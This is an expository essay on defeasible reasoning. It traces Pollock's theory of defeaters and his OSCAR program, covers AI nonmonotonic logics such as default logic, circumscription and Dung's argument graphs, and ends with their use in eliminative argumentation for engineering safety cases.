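# Defeasible reasoning: from Pollock's epistemology to AI safety assurance arguments

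## Reasons, defeaters and Pollock's OSCAR

Defeasible reasoning reaches conclusions that are reasonable given the information at hand but that new information can undo. Someone who sees a grey-looking wall concludes that the wall is grey, then withdraws that conclusion after noticing how dim the light is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such an argument "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". The premises support the conclusion, but it could be false even if they are true.

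Logicians call deductive logic monotonic because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Defeasible reasoning is nonmonotonic because an added premise can remove a conclusion. In *Defeasible Reasoning* (2007), Pollock gives the example of a traveller who has seen many swans, all of them white, and infers that all swans are white. The traveller then sees a black swan in Australia and has to drop the conclusion, even though every earlier observation still stands. This could not happen with a deductive argument, since nobody can rationally give up its conclusion and keep all its premises.

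Engineers face the same situation in assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. In a safety case for a railway signal, engineers might argue from tests and circuit analysis that the signal turns red whenever it fails. If someone later finds a kind of fault that the tests didn't cover, the conclusion loses its support, even though every recorded test result is still correct.

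The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from law. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a claim that a contract exists can meet the standard definition and still fail because special conditions defeat it. Roderick Chisholm brought the term into the theory of knowledge in 1957, arguing that an experience of something red entitles a person to presume that something red is there, unless the surroundings turn out to be abnormal. A year later Stephen Toulmin, building on Hart, separated the warrant that licenses a step in an argument from the rebuttals that can block it. None of them worked out how to reach a verdict from many interacting arguments, some for a conclusion and some against. The American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) had a formal account of this by 1979 but did not publish it for years because, as he later explained, "being ignorant of AI, I did not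 think anyone would be interested". Meanwhile, researchers in artificial intelligence were inventing nonmonotonic logics, among them Reiter's default logic and McCarthy's circumscription.

### Reasons and defeaters

Pollock treats reasoning as building arguments, with reasons as the links. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) distinguishes conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which create only a defeasible presumption in favor of theirs. Only a step that rests on a prima facie reason can be defeated, because a person who accepts the premises of a deductive step cannot consistently reject its conclusion.

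In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, which is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. If a trustworthy person who has handled the object in daylight reports that it is white, the report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose instead that red lamps are shining on the object, and that red light can make things look red when they are not. This is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. It gives no reason to think that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red under red lamps. Formally, if P is a prima facie reason for Q, Pollock defines an undercutting defeater as any reason to deny that P would not be true unless Q were true.

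Unlike undercutting, rebutting works in both directions, since a reason for "red" and a reason for "not red" conflict with each other. The fact about the lamps undercuts the inference to "red", but that inference does not affect the fact about the lamps. Once the inference is undercut, the reasoner should have no opinion about the object's colour.

Pollock thought that a large share of everyday inference rests on one prima facie reason, the statistical syllogism. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, states it in this way:

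- If r > 0.5, then "c is G, and prob(F|G) is at least r" is a prima facie reason for "c is F". The higher r is, the stronger the reason.

It comes with its own undercutter, the subproperty defeater:

- "c is also H, and prob(F|G and H) differs from prob(F|G)."

An invented example shows how they work together. Suppose that 95 percent of the letters posted in a certain town arrive the next day. A letter posted there gives a prima facie reason, with r = 0.95, to expect it the next day. But this letter was posted on a Saturday, and only 20 percent of the town's Saturday letters arrive the next day. That gives a reason, with r = 0.8, to expect that it will not. If strength alone decided the matter, the first argument would prevail even though it uses less information. The subproperty defeater prevents this. Because the letter belongs to a narrower class with a different probability, the defeater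 undercuts the inference from the wider class and leaves only the Saturday argument. If the Saturday figure were 97 percent, the defeater would still undercut the first inference, but the Saturday argument would support the same conclusion more strongly.

Several logicians wanted a third, general kind of defeater, by which the more specific of two conflicting arguments always defeats the other. Pollock replied that every convincing example he had seen was a case of the statistical syllogism, or of a few similar patterns that require a reasoner to use all the evidence, and that undercutting already covered them. His own rule needed the further restriction that the property F be "projectible" with respect to G, meaning roughly that it is the kind of property from which one may generalise. He admitted that nobody had said exactly which properties those are.

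### Status assignments

Any moderately sophisticated reasoner will have arguments for defeaters, arguments for defeaters of those defeaters, and so on. Pollock represented all of these arguments in one diagram, called an inference graph. Each node is a conclusion as reached by one particular argument. Support links run to a node from its immediate ancestors, which are the nodes the reasoner inferred it from, and defeat links run to it from its defeaters. The problem is then to work out from the graph what the reasoner should believe.

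His solution of 1994 and 1995 labels the nodes "defeated" or "undefeated" under three rules:

1. A premise that nothing defeats gets "undefeated".
2. Any other node gets "undefeated" if and only if all its immediate ancestors have "undefeated" and all its defeaters have "defeated".
3. A node gets "defeated" if and only if some immediate ancestor has "defeated" or some defeater has "undefeated".

A labelling may leave some nodes blank. It is a status assignment if it obeys the rules and labelling any more nodes would break them. A conclusion deserves belief only if its node is undefeated in every status assignment. A node that is undefeated in some assignments but defeated in others is provisionally defeated, and one that is undefeated in none is defeated outright.

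An argument is reinstated when its defeater is itself defeated. The swan example shows this once two more people are added. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Nothing defeats Simon's remark, so the undercutter it supports is labelled "undefeated". By the third rule, Herbert's conclusion is then labelled "defeated". Herbert's conclusion was the only defeater of "all swans are white", so by the second rule that belief is labelled "undefeated". No other labelling obeys the rules, so the belief stands. Simon's remark removes an objection to the belief without adding evidence for it.

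The result is different when two equally good arguments defeat each other. Jones comes in from outside and says that it is raining. Smith, who is equally reliable, comes in and says that it is not. If "raining" is labelled undefeated, "not raining" must be defeated, but the reverse labelling satisfies the rules just as well. The two conclusions cannot both be undefeated, because each would then have an undefeated defeater. They cannot both be defeated either, because each would then have only defeated defeaters and would have to be undefeated. So there are exactly two status assignments, neither conclusion is undefeated in both, and the reasoner should believe neither. Pollock called this collective defeat. This is also why the second rule applies to each assignment and not to the final verdict, where both conclusions are defeated although neither has an undefeated defeater.

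Some theorists let a reasoner break such ties at random. Pollock thought this confused what to believe with what to do. It is sensible to choose between two equally good picnic sites at random, but a doctor with equal evidence for two diseases should not choose a diagnosis that way. Treating the wrong disease could do more harm than waiting, and the doctor can only take that into account by first admitting ignorance.

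Blank nodes handle arguments that defeat themselves. For example, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so we infer that the elephant looks pink, and therefore that it is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants, which undercuts the first inference. Marking its conclusion undefeated therefore leads to its defeat, while marking it defeated removes the argument against it. The only status assignment leaves the conclusion blank, and a blank node does not count as undefeated, so we should not conclude that the elephant is pink. Conclusions unconnected with Robert keep their status. Pollock counted this as an advantage over default logic, in which one argument of this form can undermine every other conclusion in the system.

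### OSCAR, and why it could not wait

Pollock built the theory into a computer program, OSCAR, and wrote most of it himself in the programming language LISP. The OSCAR Project explains that he built it because people who test a theory of rationality from the armchair can handle only simple examples, and often misjudge even those.

OSCAR was built on a theorem prover that used natural deduction, the style of proof in which one supposes something, derives a result and then discharges the supposition. It was interest-driven, meaning that it reasoned backward from the question it had to answer, to find what would settle it, as well as forward from its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* prints a small, purely deductive run. From "if p then q" and "if q or s then r", OSCAR had to establish "if p then r", which it listed as a conclusion "of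 ultimate interest". It simplified the second premise to "if q then r", supposed p, derived q and then r, discharged the supposition, and reported an undefeated argument of strength 1.0. When a step was defeasible, OSCAR also added possible defeaters of that step to the questions it was working on, and from time to time it recomputed which nodes of the graph were undefeated.

A more cautious design would hold back each conclusion until the program had ruled out every defeater. This is impossible for any reasoner that uses full first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), as Reiter and David Israel both observed in 1980. If the program infers P defeasibly, P cannot stand if its negation, not-P, is a theorem of logic, so the program would first have to establish that not-P is not a theorem. A machine can list all the theorems, so it will eventually find not-P if not-P is a theorem. But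 by a result of Alonzo Church, no mechanical procedure can list all the non-theorems. If not-P is not a theorem, the program may search forever without finding that out, and so never assert P. To avoid missing conclusions it ought to draw, a reasoner must therefore draw some before it has ruled out every defeater, and it will sometimes have to withdraw them later.

OSCAR drew conclusions without waiting to finish checking for defeaters. Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, describes its reasoning as "doubly defeasible". New information could overturn a conclusion, as in any nonmonotonic system, but so could further reasoning from the same information, because the program might construct an argument for a defeater. Other implemented systems, he writes, had avoided the problem by using only weak languages, such as propositional logic, in which a machine can always finish the check.

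This gave Pollock two standards for a belief. A belief is justified if it is undefeated in the graph of all the reasoning done so far. It is warranted if it would be undefeated in the ideal graph, which contains all the reasoning that anyone could do from the same premises. (Koons (2025), in *John Pollock's System*, instead applies "warranted" to any node that is undefeated in every status assignment of a given graph.) People reason to reach warranted beliefs, but they have to act on what is justified by the reasoning done so far. Reviewers who have looked hard for defects in a safety case and found none are in the same position, because a longer search of the same documents could still find one.

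### How strong is a reason?

The account so far treats all arguments as equally strong, which is unrealistic. Pollock changed his mind more than once about how to account for differences in strength, but from the 1990s onward he kept the weakest-link principle, which holds that an argument is as strong as the weakest of its premises and reasons, however many it has. He argued for decades against the obvious alternative of treating degrees of justification as probabilities.

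His simplest objection is that the probability of many premises all being true can be low even when each is very likely. If 100 independent premises each have probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so on the probabilistic view nobody could be justified in relying on all of them together. Yet an engineer will readily compute the size of a bridge girder from a hundred measurements. His second objection is that a reasoner could not store all the probabilities it would need. Probabilities of combinations do not in general follow from the probabilities of their parts, so 300 beliefs would require about 2 to the power of 300 stored conditional probabilities. That is about 10 to the power of 90, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (2010), Pollock adds a third objection,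 that every necessary truth has probability 1. If justification were probability, mathematicians would have been completely justified in believing Fermat's last theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it.

Bart Verheij, who works on artificial intelligence and argumentation, answered two of these objections in *Arguments and Their Strength* (2014). He accepts that presumptive conclusions cannot always be combined. If one witness accuses one suspect and a second witness accuses another, each accusation has some support, but their conjunction may have none. On Fermat's Last Theorem, he distinguishes ideal from actual justification. The theorem was always justified by the ideal standard, but nobody had actually justified it until Wiles did. Verheij deliberately sets aside Pollock's worries about computation, so he leaves the storage objection unanswered.

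The first objection looks weaker in a safety case than on the building site. If a system is safe only when a hundred independent claims all hold, and each has a 0.99 chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.37. The weakest-link principle gives 0.99. Pollock never offered that number as a chance of success, but a reader of a safety case could easily mistake it for one.

In Pollock's earlier work, a defeater weaker than its target had no effect on it. By 2001 he thought such a defeater could act as a "diminisher", which lowers the justification of a conclusion without destroying it. If an argument has strength x and the argument against it has strength y, the remaining strength is x − y, or zero if y is at least x. He measured strength on a logarithmic scale so that this subtraction would make sense. A reason as good as a statistical syllogism with probability r has strength log(r/(1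 − r)).

In Pollock's 2010 example, a weatherman who is right 90 percent of the time predicts rain, while Smith, who forecasts from an aching bunion and is right 80 percent of the time, predicts none. On the 2001 scale, the odds are 9 to 1 for rain and 4 to 1 against. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the odds, which leaves 2.25 to 1 for rain, equivalent to a single reason with a probability of about 0.69. If Smith were right 89 percent of the time, the result would be about 0.53, leaving almost no case for rain. These answers are sensible, but they are rather awkward for Pollock, an opponent of probabilism, because Bayes' theorem gives the same ones if rain was as likely as not beforehand and each forecaster's errors are independent of the other's and equally common in both directions.

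Diminishing also allows two defeaters to succeed together where neither would alone. For example, an insurer might be certain that Helen is a woman and fairly sure that she drives recklessly. The insurer should base her accident risk on the statistics for reckless drivers, but applying them depends on the less certain fact. The rebutting and undercutting defeaters they provide are therefore each weaker than the argument from the statistics for women drivers in general. In Pollock's calculation, the undercutter first weakens that argument, and the rebutter then defeats the weakened argument.

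Pollock did not allow the same for arguments in favour of a conclusion. Two people's reports of rain seem to justify believing it better than one person's, but he attributed this to separate knowledge that what two independent witnesses agree on is usually true. If the two are known to be jokers who back up each other's stories, the second report makes the belief less justified. He conceded that people also expect two positive medical tests to count for more than one when nobody knows the joint probability. He still rejected a general rule of accrual, because applying it would require distinguishing independent arguments from disguised copies of one argument, and no quick computation can do that.

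### What later researchers kept

Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* (2012), count Pollock among the founders of their field. They credit him with the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters, one of the first nonmonotonic logics with explicit arguments, and the labelling of arguments to determine which survive. Other researchers later proved that his 1994 and 1995 semantics is equivalent to one that Phan Minh Dung defined for abstract argument graphs, and that his first semantics matches another of Dung's if no argument defeats itself. Few researchers took up his work on suppositional and resource-bounded reasoning. He assumed that all reasons can be ranked on a single scale of strength, which excludes reasons whose strengths cannot be compared.

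The status assignments had a flaw that Pollock came to find intolerable. Suppose Albert and Donald contradict each other about whether a suspect hit the victim. If Albert and Bob also call each other unreliable, Donald's statement is only provisionally defeated, and nobody should believe either side. If the accusations instead form a ring of three, from Albert to Bob to Carole and back to Albert, the rules make Donald's statement undefeated. It is hard to see why Donald's credibility should depend on whether the number of quarrelling witnesses is odd or even. Pollock replaced the semantics in 2009, in one of his last publications. Trevor Bench-Capon disagrees that this was necessary, arguing that odd rings are paradoxes and even rings are dilemmas, and so should be treated differently.

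Pollock had no undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a premise or a piece of evidence. He asked what follows defeasibly from information already accepted as sound. This gap matters more to safety engineers, who have adopted the vocabulary of defeaters. Later systems, such as the ASPIC framework that Prakken helped to develop, added attacks on premises to Pollock's two kinds of defeater.

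Other researchers went further and kept only the attacks on premises. In their systems every inference is deductive, so only the premises can be challenged. Prakken and Horty think this a poor model of most argument. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. These statements can all be true, and a defeasible reasoner can accept them without concluding whether Nixon was a pacifist. A deductive reconstruction has to add unstated premises, for instance that Nixon was a normal Quaker, and then reject one of them. Critics have also found that such reconstructions can give counterintuitive results, because the "if … then" of classical logic is too strong to express "normally". Prakken and Horty call the translation unnatural, and they credit Pollock with showing that defeasible reasoning cannot in general be reduced to deductive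 logic in this way. An engineer might still choose a deductive reconstruction for a particular safety case, because it would make the assumption that nothing is abnormal an explicit premise, and a reviewer could ask for evidence of it.

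## Computing which conclusions survive: default logic, circumscription and argument graphs

Pollock began with perception and testimony, while researchers in artificial intelligence came to defeasible reasoning from the more practical problem of getting a program to predict the results of an action. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes devised a formal language for this, the situation calculus. In it, an event leads from one situation to the next, and axioms state which facts hold in each. Suppose one axiom says that people are awake after waking up, and John wakes up and then eats breakfast. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) points out that the axiom does not imply that he is still awake afterwards. In deductive logic, any event might change any fact unless an axiom rules it out, so someone has to write a further axiom for each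 fact that breakfast leaves unchanged. The need to state all these non-changes is called the frame problem.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that could prevent an action from having its usual effect. Turning the key starts a car, but not if the battery is flat, the tank is empty or the engine is missing. People cope with both problems by presuming that facts persist and actions work unless they have reason to think otherwise. In 1980 a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* presented three logics for presumptions of this kind, including Reiter's default logic and McCarthy's circumscription. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński call the issue's papers the main catalysts for the study of nonmonotonic reasoning as a separate field.

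### Default logic

Raymond Reiter kept ordinary logic for the facts and added defeasible inference rules to it. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, describes the conclusions of these rules as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. Each rule, or default, has this form:

- prerequisite : justification / conclusion

It means that anyone who believes the prerequisite, and whose beliefs are consistent with the justification, should believe the conclusion. "Birds normally fly" becomes:

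- bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

If all we know about Tweety is that he is a bird, nothing contradicts "Tweety flies", so we conclude that he does. If we then learn that he is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the justification is no longer consistent with our beliefs, so the default does not apply and we withdraw the conclusion.

The difficulty lies in saying what the justification must be consistent with. The facts alone are not enough, because the conclusions of other defaults may contradict it. It has to be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up believing, but that depends on which defaults apply. Reiter's way out of the circle was to guess the final set of beliefs and then check the guess. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give the definition in this form. For any guess S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set U such that:

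1. U contains all the facts.
2. U contains everything that follows from its members by classical logic.
3. If A : B / C is a default, U contains A, and S does not imply not-B, then U contains C.

The guess S is an extension if it is a fixed point of Γ, meaning that Γ(S) = S. Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. If S contains just this fact and its consequences, it does not contradict "Tweety flies", so the default applies. Γ(S) then contains a belief that S lacks, and the guess fails. If S also contains "Tweety flies", Γ(S) is the same as S, so S is an extension. A guess that contains "Tweety does not fly" would block the default, but nothing in the theory supports that belief, so Γ(S) leaves it out and the guess fails.

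A theory can have more than one extension. In the "Nixon diamond", Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and by default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Guessing that he was a pacifist blocks the Republican default, and the Quaker default then yields the conclusion that was guessed. The opposite guess works in the same way, so the theory has two extensions.

A theory can also have no extension. Suppose a default has no prerequisite, the justification not-a and the conclusion a. If a guess leaves out a, the default applies and adds it. If the guess includes a, the default is blocked and nothing supports a. No guess survives, even if the theory also contains good defaults about other matters. Pollock's elephant example, in which Robert's report undercuts itself, has the same problem.

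When there are several extensions, a sceptical reasoner accepts only conclusions that belong to all of them, while a credulous reasoner accepts any conclusion that belongs to at least one. A sceptical reasoner therefore draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Reiter thought of default reasoning as choosing one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott object that there is no general procedure for isolating a single extension. In planning and diagnosis, however, several extensions can be useful, because each represents a possible solution. Answer set programming, which researchers have since applied to assurance cases, treats extensions this way.

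The penguin example is harder if "penguins do not fly" is also only a default. The theory then has two extensions, just as in Nixon's case, although the rule about penguins should clearly win. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposed a formal preference for the more specific explanation, and John Horty later added priorities among defaults. The author of the theory can also write the exception into the rule about birds:

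- bird(x) : flies(x) and not penguin(x) / flies(x)

This leaves one extension, in which Tweety does not fly. But the author has to think of penguins when writing a rule about birds.

Default logic also handles arguments by cases badly. If Smith is either Amish or a Quaker, and members of both groups are normally pacifists, it seems reasonable to conclude that Smith is a pacifist. Beirlaen, Heyninck and Straßer (2017) explain in *Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation* that Reiter's logic does not support this kind of conclusion. Neither default applies, because neither prerequisite is established on its own. An engineer who argues that every fault is either mechanical or electrical, and that the system normally survives either kind, would face the same problem.

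The difficulty of the computation depends on the logical language. For first-order logic, Brewka and colleagues report that the main reasoning problems are not even semi-decidable, which means that no program can confirm every correct conclusion, even with unlimited time. In propositional logic the search is finite, because every extension consists of what follows from the facts together with the conclusions of some subset of the defaults. A set of n defaults has 2^n subsets, or about a million for 20 defaults.

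### Circumscription and the Yale shooting problem

McCarthy added no new inference rules. He wrote defaults as ordinary statements with an explicit exception, and then assumed that there were as few exceptions as possible. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, describes the idea as jumping to the conclusion that the objects known to have a property are the only ones that have it. In a later version, McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied it mostly to abnormality. The rule about birds becomes:

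- For every x, if bird(x) and not ab(x), then flies(x).

Here ab(x) means that x is abnormal as far as flying is concerned. Circumscribing ab means adding the claim that no smaller set of abnormal things would satisfy the axioms. A standard formula for this is:

- A(ab, Z) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z [A(p, z) ∧ p < ab]

A(ab, Z) stands for the axioms. Z stands for the predicates, such as "flies", that may change as the set of abnormal things is made smaller. The expression p < ab means that the things with property p are a proper subset of the abnormal things.

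The formula is easier to understand in terms of models, which are complete descriptions of a way things could be in which every axiom is true. A deductive conclusion has to be true in all models, but a circumscriptive conclusion only has to be true in the minimal ones, where the set of abnormal things cannot be made smaller without violating an axiom. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, he is not abnormal in any minimal model, so we conclude that he flies. Once we add that he is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, he is abnormal in every model, and we no longer conclude that he flies, though we still conclude that other birds do.

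For Nixon, we need one abnormality predicate for Quakers and another for Republicans. In one of the two minimal models he is an abnormal Quaker and not a pacifist, and in the other he is an abnormal Republican and a pacifist. Circumscription is sceptical by definition, because it accepts only what is true in every minimal model. It does give one new conclusion, that Nixon is abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican.

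McCarthy hoped that minimising abnormality would solve the frame problem. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tested this with a short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. McDermott was the co-author of the third logic in the 1980 special issue, which turned out to have the same difficulty. They used four axioms:

1. A person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
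3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun causes death, and is abnormal with respect to staying alive.
4. A fact that holds before an event still holds afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. The axioms don't link waiting to any change, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. This outcome is a minimal model, with a single abnormality at the moment of the shot. In another minimal model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. That model also has a single abnormality, and no model can have fewer. Circumscription therefore cannot conclude that the person is dead. Hanks and McDermott's version in default logic has two corresponding extensions, and a credulous reasoner could choose the one in which the person survives.

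People reject the second story because they reason forward in time and let each fact persist until something changes it, which favours late abnormalities. Yoav Shoham built a logic on this preference, and Vladimir Lifschitz revised circumscription so that a formula could be used to specify which abnormalities to minimise first. The preference is not always right, since a gun left for several years may well no longer be loaded. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) proposed instead that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose.

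Hanks and McDermott thought such repairs defeated the original purpose, which was to find a simple addition to logic that would produce the right conclusions in any subject. With the repairs, somebody had to work out the right conclusions first and then look for a formula that produced them. This objection matters for safety arguments, which assume that a system's properties persist whenever they treat last month's test as evidence about today. A formal logic can apply that assumption consistently, but engineers still have to decide where it is reasonable.

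### Dung's argument graphs

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung stripped the problem down further. His abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. It contains nothing about their premises or conclusions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks a member. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument, and it is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. Dung used these ideas to define several kinds of extension:

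- The grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. It then takes in every argument that the set defends, again and again, until there is nothing left to add.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2020), in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, give a simplified legal example that produces a chain of three arguments. Argument A presumes that a defendant is not guilty. Argument B, based on a past conviction, holds that someone who committed homicide is guilty. Argument C, based on a later acquittal, holds that someone who committed homicide in self-defence is not. C attacks B, and B attacks A. For a new defendant who killed in self-defence, the calculation runs as follows:

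1. Nothing attacks C, so the set begins as {C}.
2. The only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B. The set therefore defends A and becomes {A, C}.
3. Only B is left. C attacks it and nothing attacks C, so the set cannot defend B and the calculation stops.

C reinstates A, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and the defendant is not guilty. Before the acquittal there was no C, so nothing attacked B and the verdict would have been guilty. In a finite graph without cycles, such as this one, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

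The definitions can give different extensions when attacks form a cycle. The two arguments about Nixon attack each other, so neither is unattacked and the grounded extension is empty. But each argument can defend itself against the other, so each forms a preferred extension on its own, and both extensions are stable.

Suppose that A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. An admissible set containing A would have to attack C, but only B attacks C, and A attacks B. The same problem rules out B and C. The only admissible set is therefore the empty set, which is both the grounded extension and the only preferred one. There is no stable extension, because a conflict-free set can contain at most one of the three arguments, and that argument attacks only one of the other two. Stable extensions thus share a weakness with Reiter's, since an unresolvable cycle in one part of the graph can leave the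 whole graph without any.

Dung's theory settles the penguin case only if someone supplies the right attacks. "Tweety flies because he is a bird" and "Tweety does not fly because he is a penguin" attack each other, as the arguments about Nixon do. Prakken and Horty follow Pollock and add a third argument, that penguins are a kind of bird most of which cannot fly, so the rule about birds does not apply to Tweety. This argument attacks the argument that Tweety flies. Nothing attacks the third argument, so it enters the grounded extension first, followed by the argument that Tweety does not fly.

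Dung's preferred semantics is equivalent to Pollock's status assignments, with Pollock's blank nodes corresponding to undecided arguments. Dung's grounded semantics corresponds to Pollock's first semantics, published in 1987. It leaves Donald's statement undecided whether the number of witnesses accusing each other in a ring is odd or even, so it avoids the anomaly that later led Pollock to revise his theory.

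Grounded semantics is sometimes too cautious. If A and B attack each other, both attack C, and C attacks D, then every preferred extension contains D, because each contains either A or B, and both attack C. The grounded extension is empty, so it leaves D out.

The grounded extension takes little computation. Every round adds at least one argument or ends the calculation, so a graph of n arguments needs at most about n rounds. The definition of a preferred extension provides no such direct method, and a search through every possible set would cover 2^n sets. Both figures exclude the work of building the arguments. With first-order premises, that work may never end, so OSCAR had to draw conclusions before it had built them all.

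### Premises and rules inside the arguments

Knowing only that B attacks A is not enough to identify what is wrong with A. Henry Prakken's ASPIC+ framework of 2010 supplies the missing detail by describing how each argument is built. Li and Parsons describe the framework's parts in *On argumentation with purely defeasible rules*. Premises are either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can. Rules are either strict, with conclusions that hold without exception, or defeasible. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules to them. Each defeasible rule has a name, so that other arguments can conclude that the rule does not apply.

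The railway signal example illustrates the three kinds of attack. Suppose a test log records 500 faults, and the signal turned red every time. Engineers use a defeasible rule to infer from this premise that the signal turns red whenever it fails.

- An undermining attack denies an ordinary premise, for example by showing that the log belongs to a different model of signal.
- An undercutting attack denies that the rule applies, for example because all the tests took place indoors and the signal will have to work in snow.
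- A rebutting attack supports the opposite conclusion, for example with a driver's report of a failed signal that stayed green.

A rebutting attack cannot target the conclusion of a strict rule. A critic has to attack a defeasible step or an ordinary premise earlier in the argument.

ASPIC+ also distinguishes attacks from successful attacks, which it calls defeats. Rebutting and undermining attacks succeed only if the attacking argument ranks at least as high as the part it attacks, while undercutting attacks succeed regardless of ranking. Any of Dung's semantics can then be applied to the graph of defeats. If the engineers rank the driver's report below the test log, the report has no effect on the result. That may be sensible for forming beliefs, but a safety engineer would presumably still want someone to look into the report.

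Li and Parsons also show that, with suitable preferences, replacing every strict rule with a defeasible one can leave the conclusions unchanged. This is the reverse of the deductive reconstruction that Prakken and Horty criticised. The result suggests that making some steps strict affects where a critic may attack more than it affects which conclusions survive.

### Did AI's logics neglect undercutting?

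Pollock complained that AI researchers' theories of defeasible reasoning were "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve", and could not accommodate the reasoning that people actually do. Undercutting is a fair test of this complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the failure to represent undercutting defeaters among the faults of default logic. The criticism is true of "normal" defaults, the kind people mostly use, whose justification is the same as their conclusion. The only way to block such a rule is to establish that its conclusion is false, which is rebutting.

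Reiter's general rule form is more flexible, because the justification can contain something that the conclusion does not. Pollock's example of the red lamps can be written like this:

- looks_red(x) : red(x) and not ab(x) / red(x)

If we add that anything under red lamps is abnormal in this sense, the lamps block the inference and leave the object's colour open, as Pollock wanted. This works even when the evidence for the lamps is defeasible. If a witness reports the lamps and we have a second default of believing witnesses, there is one extension, in which the lamps are on and we draw no conclusion about the colour.

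Circumscription can also express an undercutter, by declaring certain things abnormal, but it handles the witness less well. In some minimal models the witness is abnormal instead of the object, so we can no longer conclude that the lamps are on. The Yale shooting problem has the same structure, since the loaded gun undercuts the presumption that the person stays alive. Hanks and McDermott's version in default logic used normal defaults that concluded "not abnormal". If persistence is instead a default that only tests whether "not abnormal" is consistent, and axiom 4 is dropped, the story in which the gun unloads itself is no longer an extension.

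So Pollock was right about how researchers used these logics, but not entirely right about what default rules can express. Prakken and Horty add that something like undercutting had appeared in Scott Fahlman's semantic networks in 1979, and that later formal treatments dropped it for simplicity.

Pollock's lottery example is harder to answer. A newspaper reports that a fair lottery has a million tickets, one of which will win. For each ticket, we have a strong reason to think it will lose. Together these conclusions imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the report. We should obviously keep believing the report, but according to Pollock, simple versions of circumscription reject it. His own 1995 semantics keeps it, because every status assignment defeats the conclusion about at least one ticket, so the argument against the report never succeeds. He acknowledged that adding priorities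 to circumscription might solve the problem, but considered them ad hoc.

In default logic, whoever writes a rule for a safety argument has to foresee exceptions and provide for undercutters in the rule itself. ASPIC+ gives every defeasible rule a name, so a reviewer who later discovers that the tests took place indoors can attack that step without rewriting it.

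## Eliminative argumentation: confidence from doubts removed

ASPIC+ lets a reviewer attack any defeasible step in an argument, but it does not help the reviewer find attacks or judge how much confidence the argument deserves once its authors have answered some of them. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein worked on both problems from 2012 to 2015 at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense.

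Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, treat the steps in an assurance case as defeasible inferences of this form:

- If E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The list of defeaters ends in dots because nobody can ever complete it. Eliminative argumentation takes rebutting and undercutting defeaters from Pollock and undermining defeaters from Prakken. In an example adapted from Toulmin, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen, unless he has renounced his citizenship (rebutting), his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled there (undercutting) or he was really born in London (undermining). A rebutting defeater here makes the claim certainly false, while Pollock's is only a reason to think the claim is false.

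They did not adopt the other half of Pollock's theory, the method for working out which of many conflicting arguments survive. They thought they could leave aside "the interplay of argument and counter-argument" because an assurance case starts with one claim and gathers support for it. Instead they used eliminative induction, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon and was developed in the twentieth century by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. On this view, a hypothesis gains support only as people rule out reasons to doubt it. A successful test adds support only if it removes a doubt that somebody has identified, and repeating the test after the doubt is gone adds nothing. If 15,000 successful trials are enough to remove a doubt about a system's failure rate, 30,000 give no more confidence.

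If engineers have identified n doubts and removed i of them, their confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". Cohen called this a Baconian probability, but it is neither a fraction nor a probability in the usual sense. Reducing 2|4 to 1|2 would hide one of the two doubts that remain. A score of 0|4 means that nobody has removed any doubts yet, not that the claim is false.

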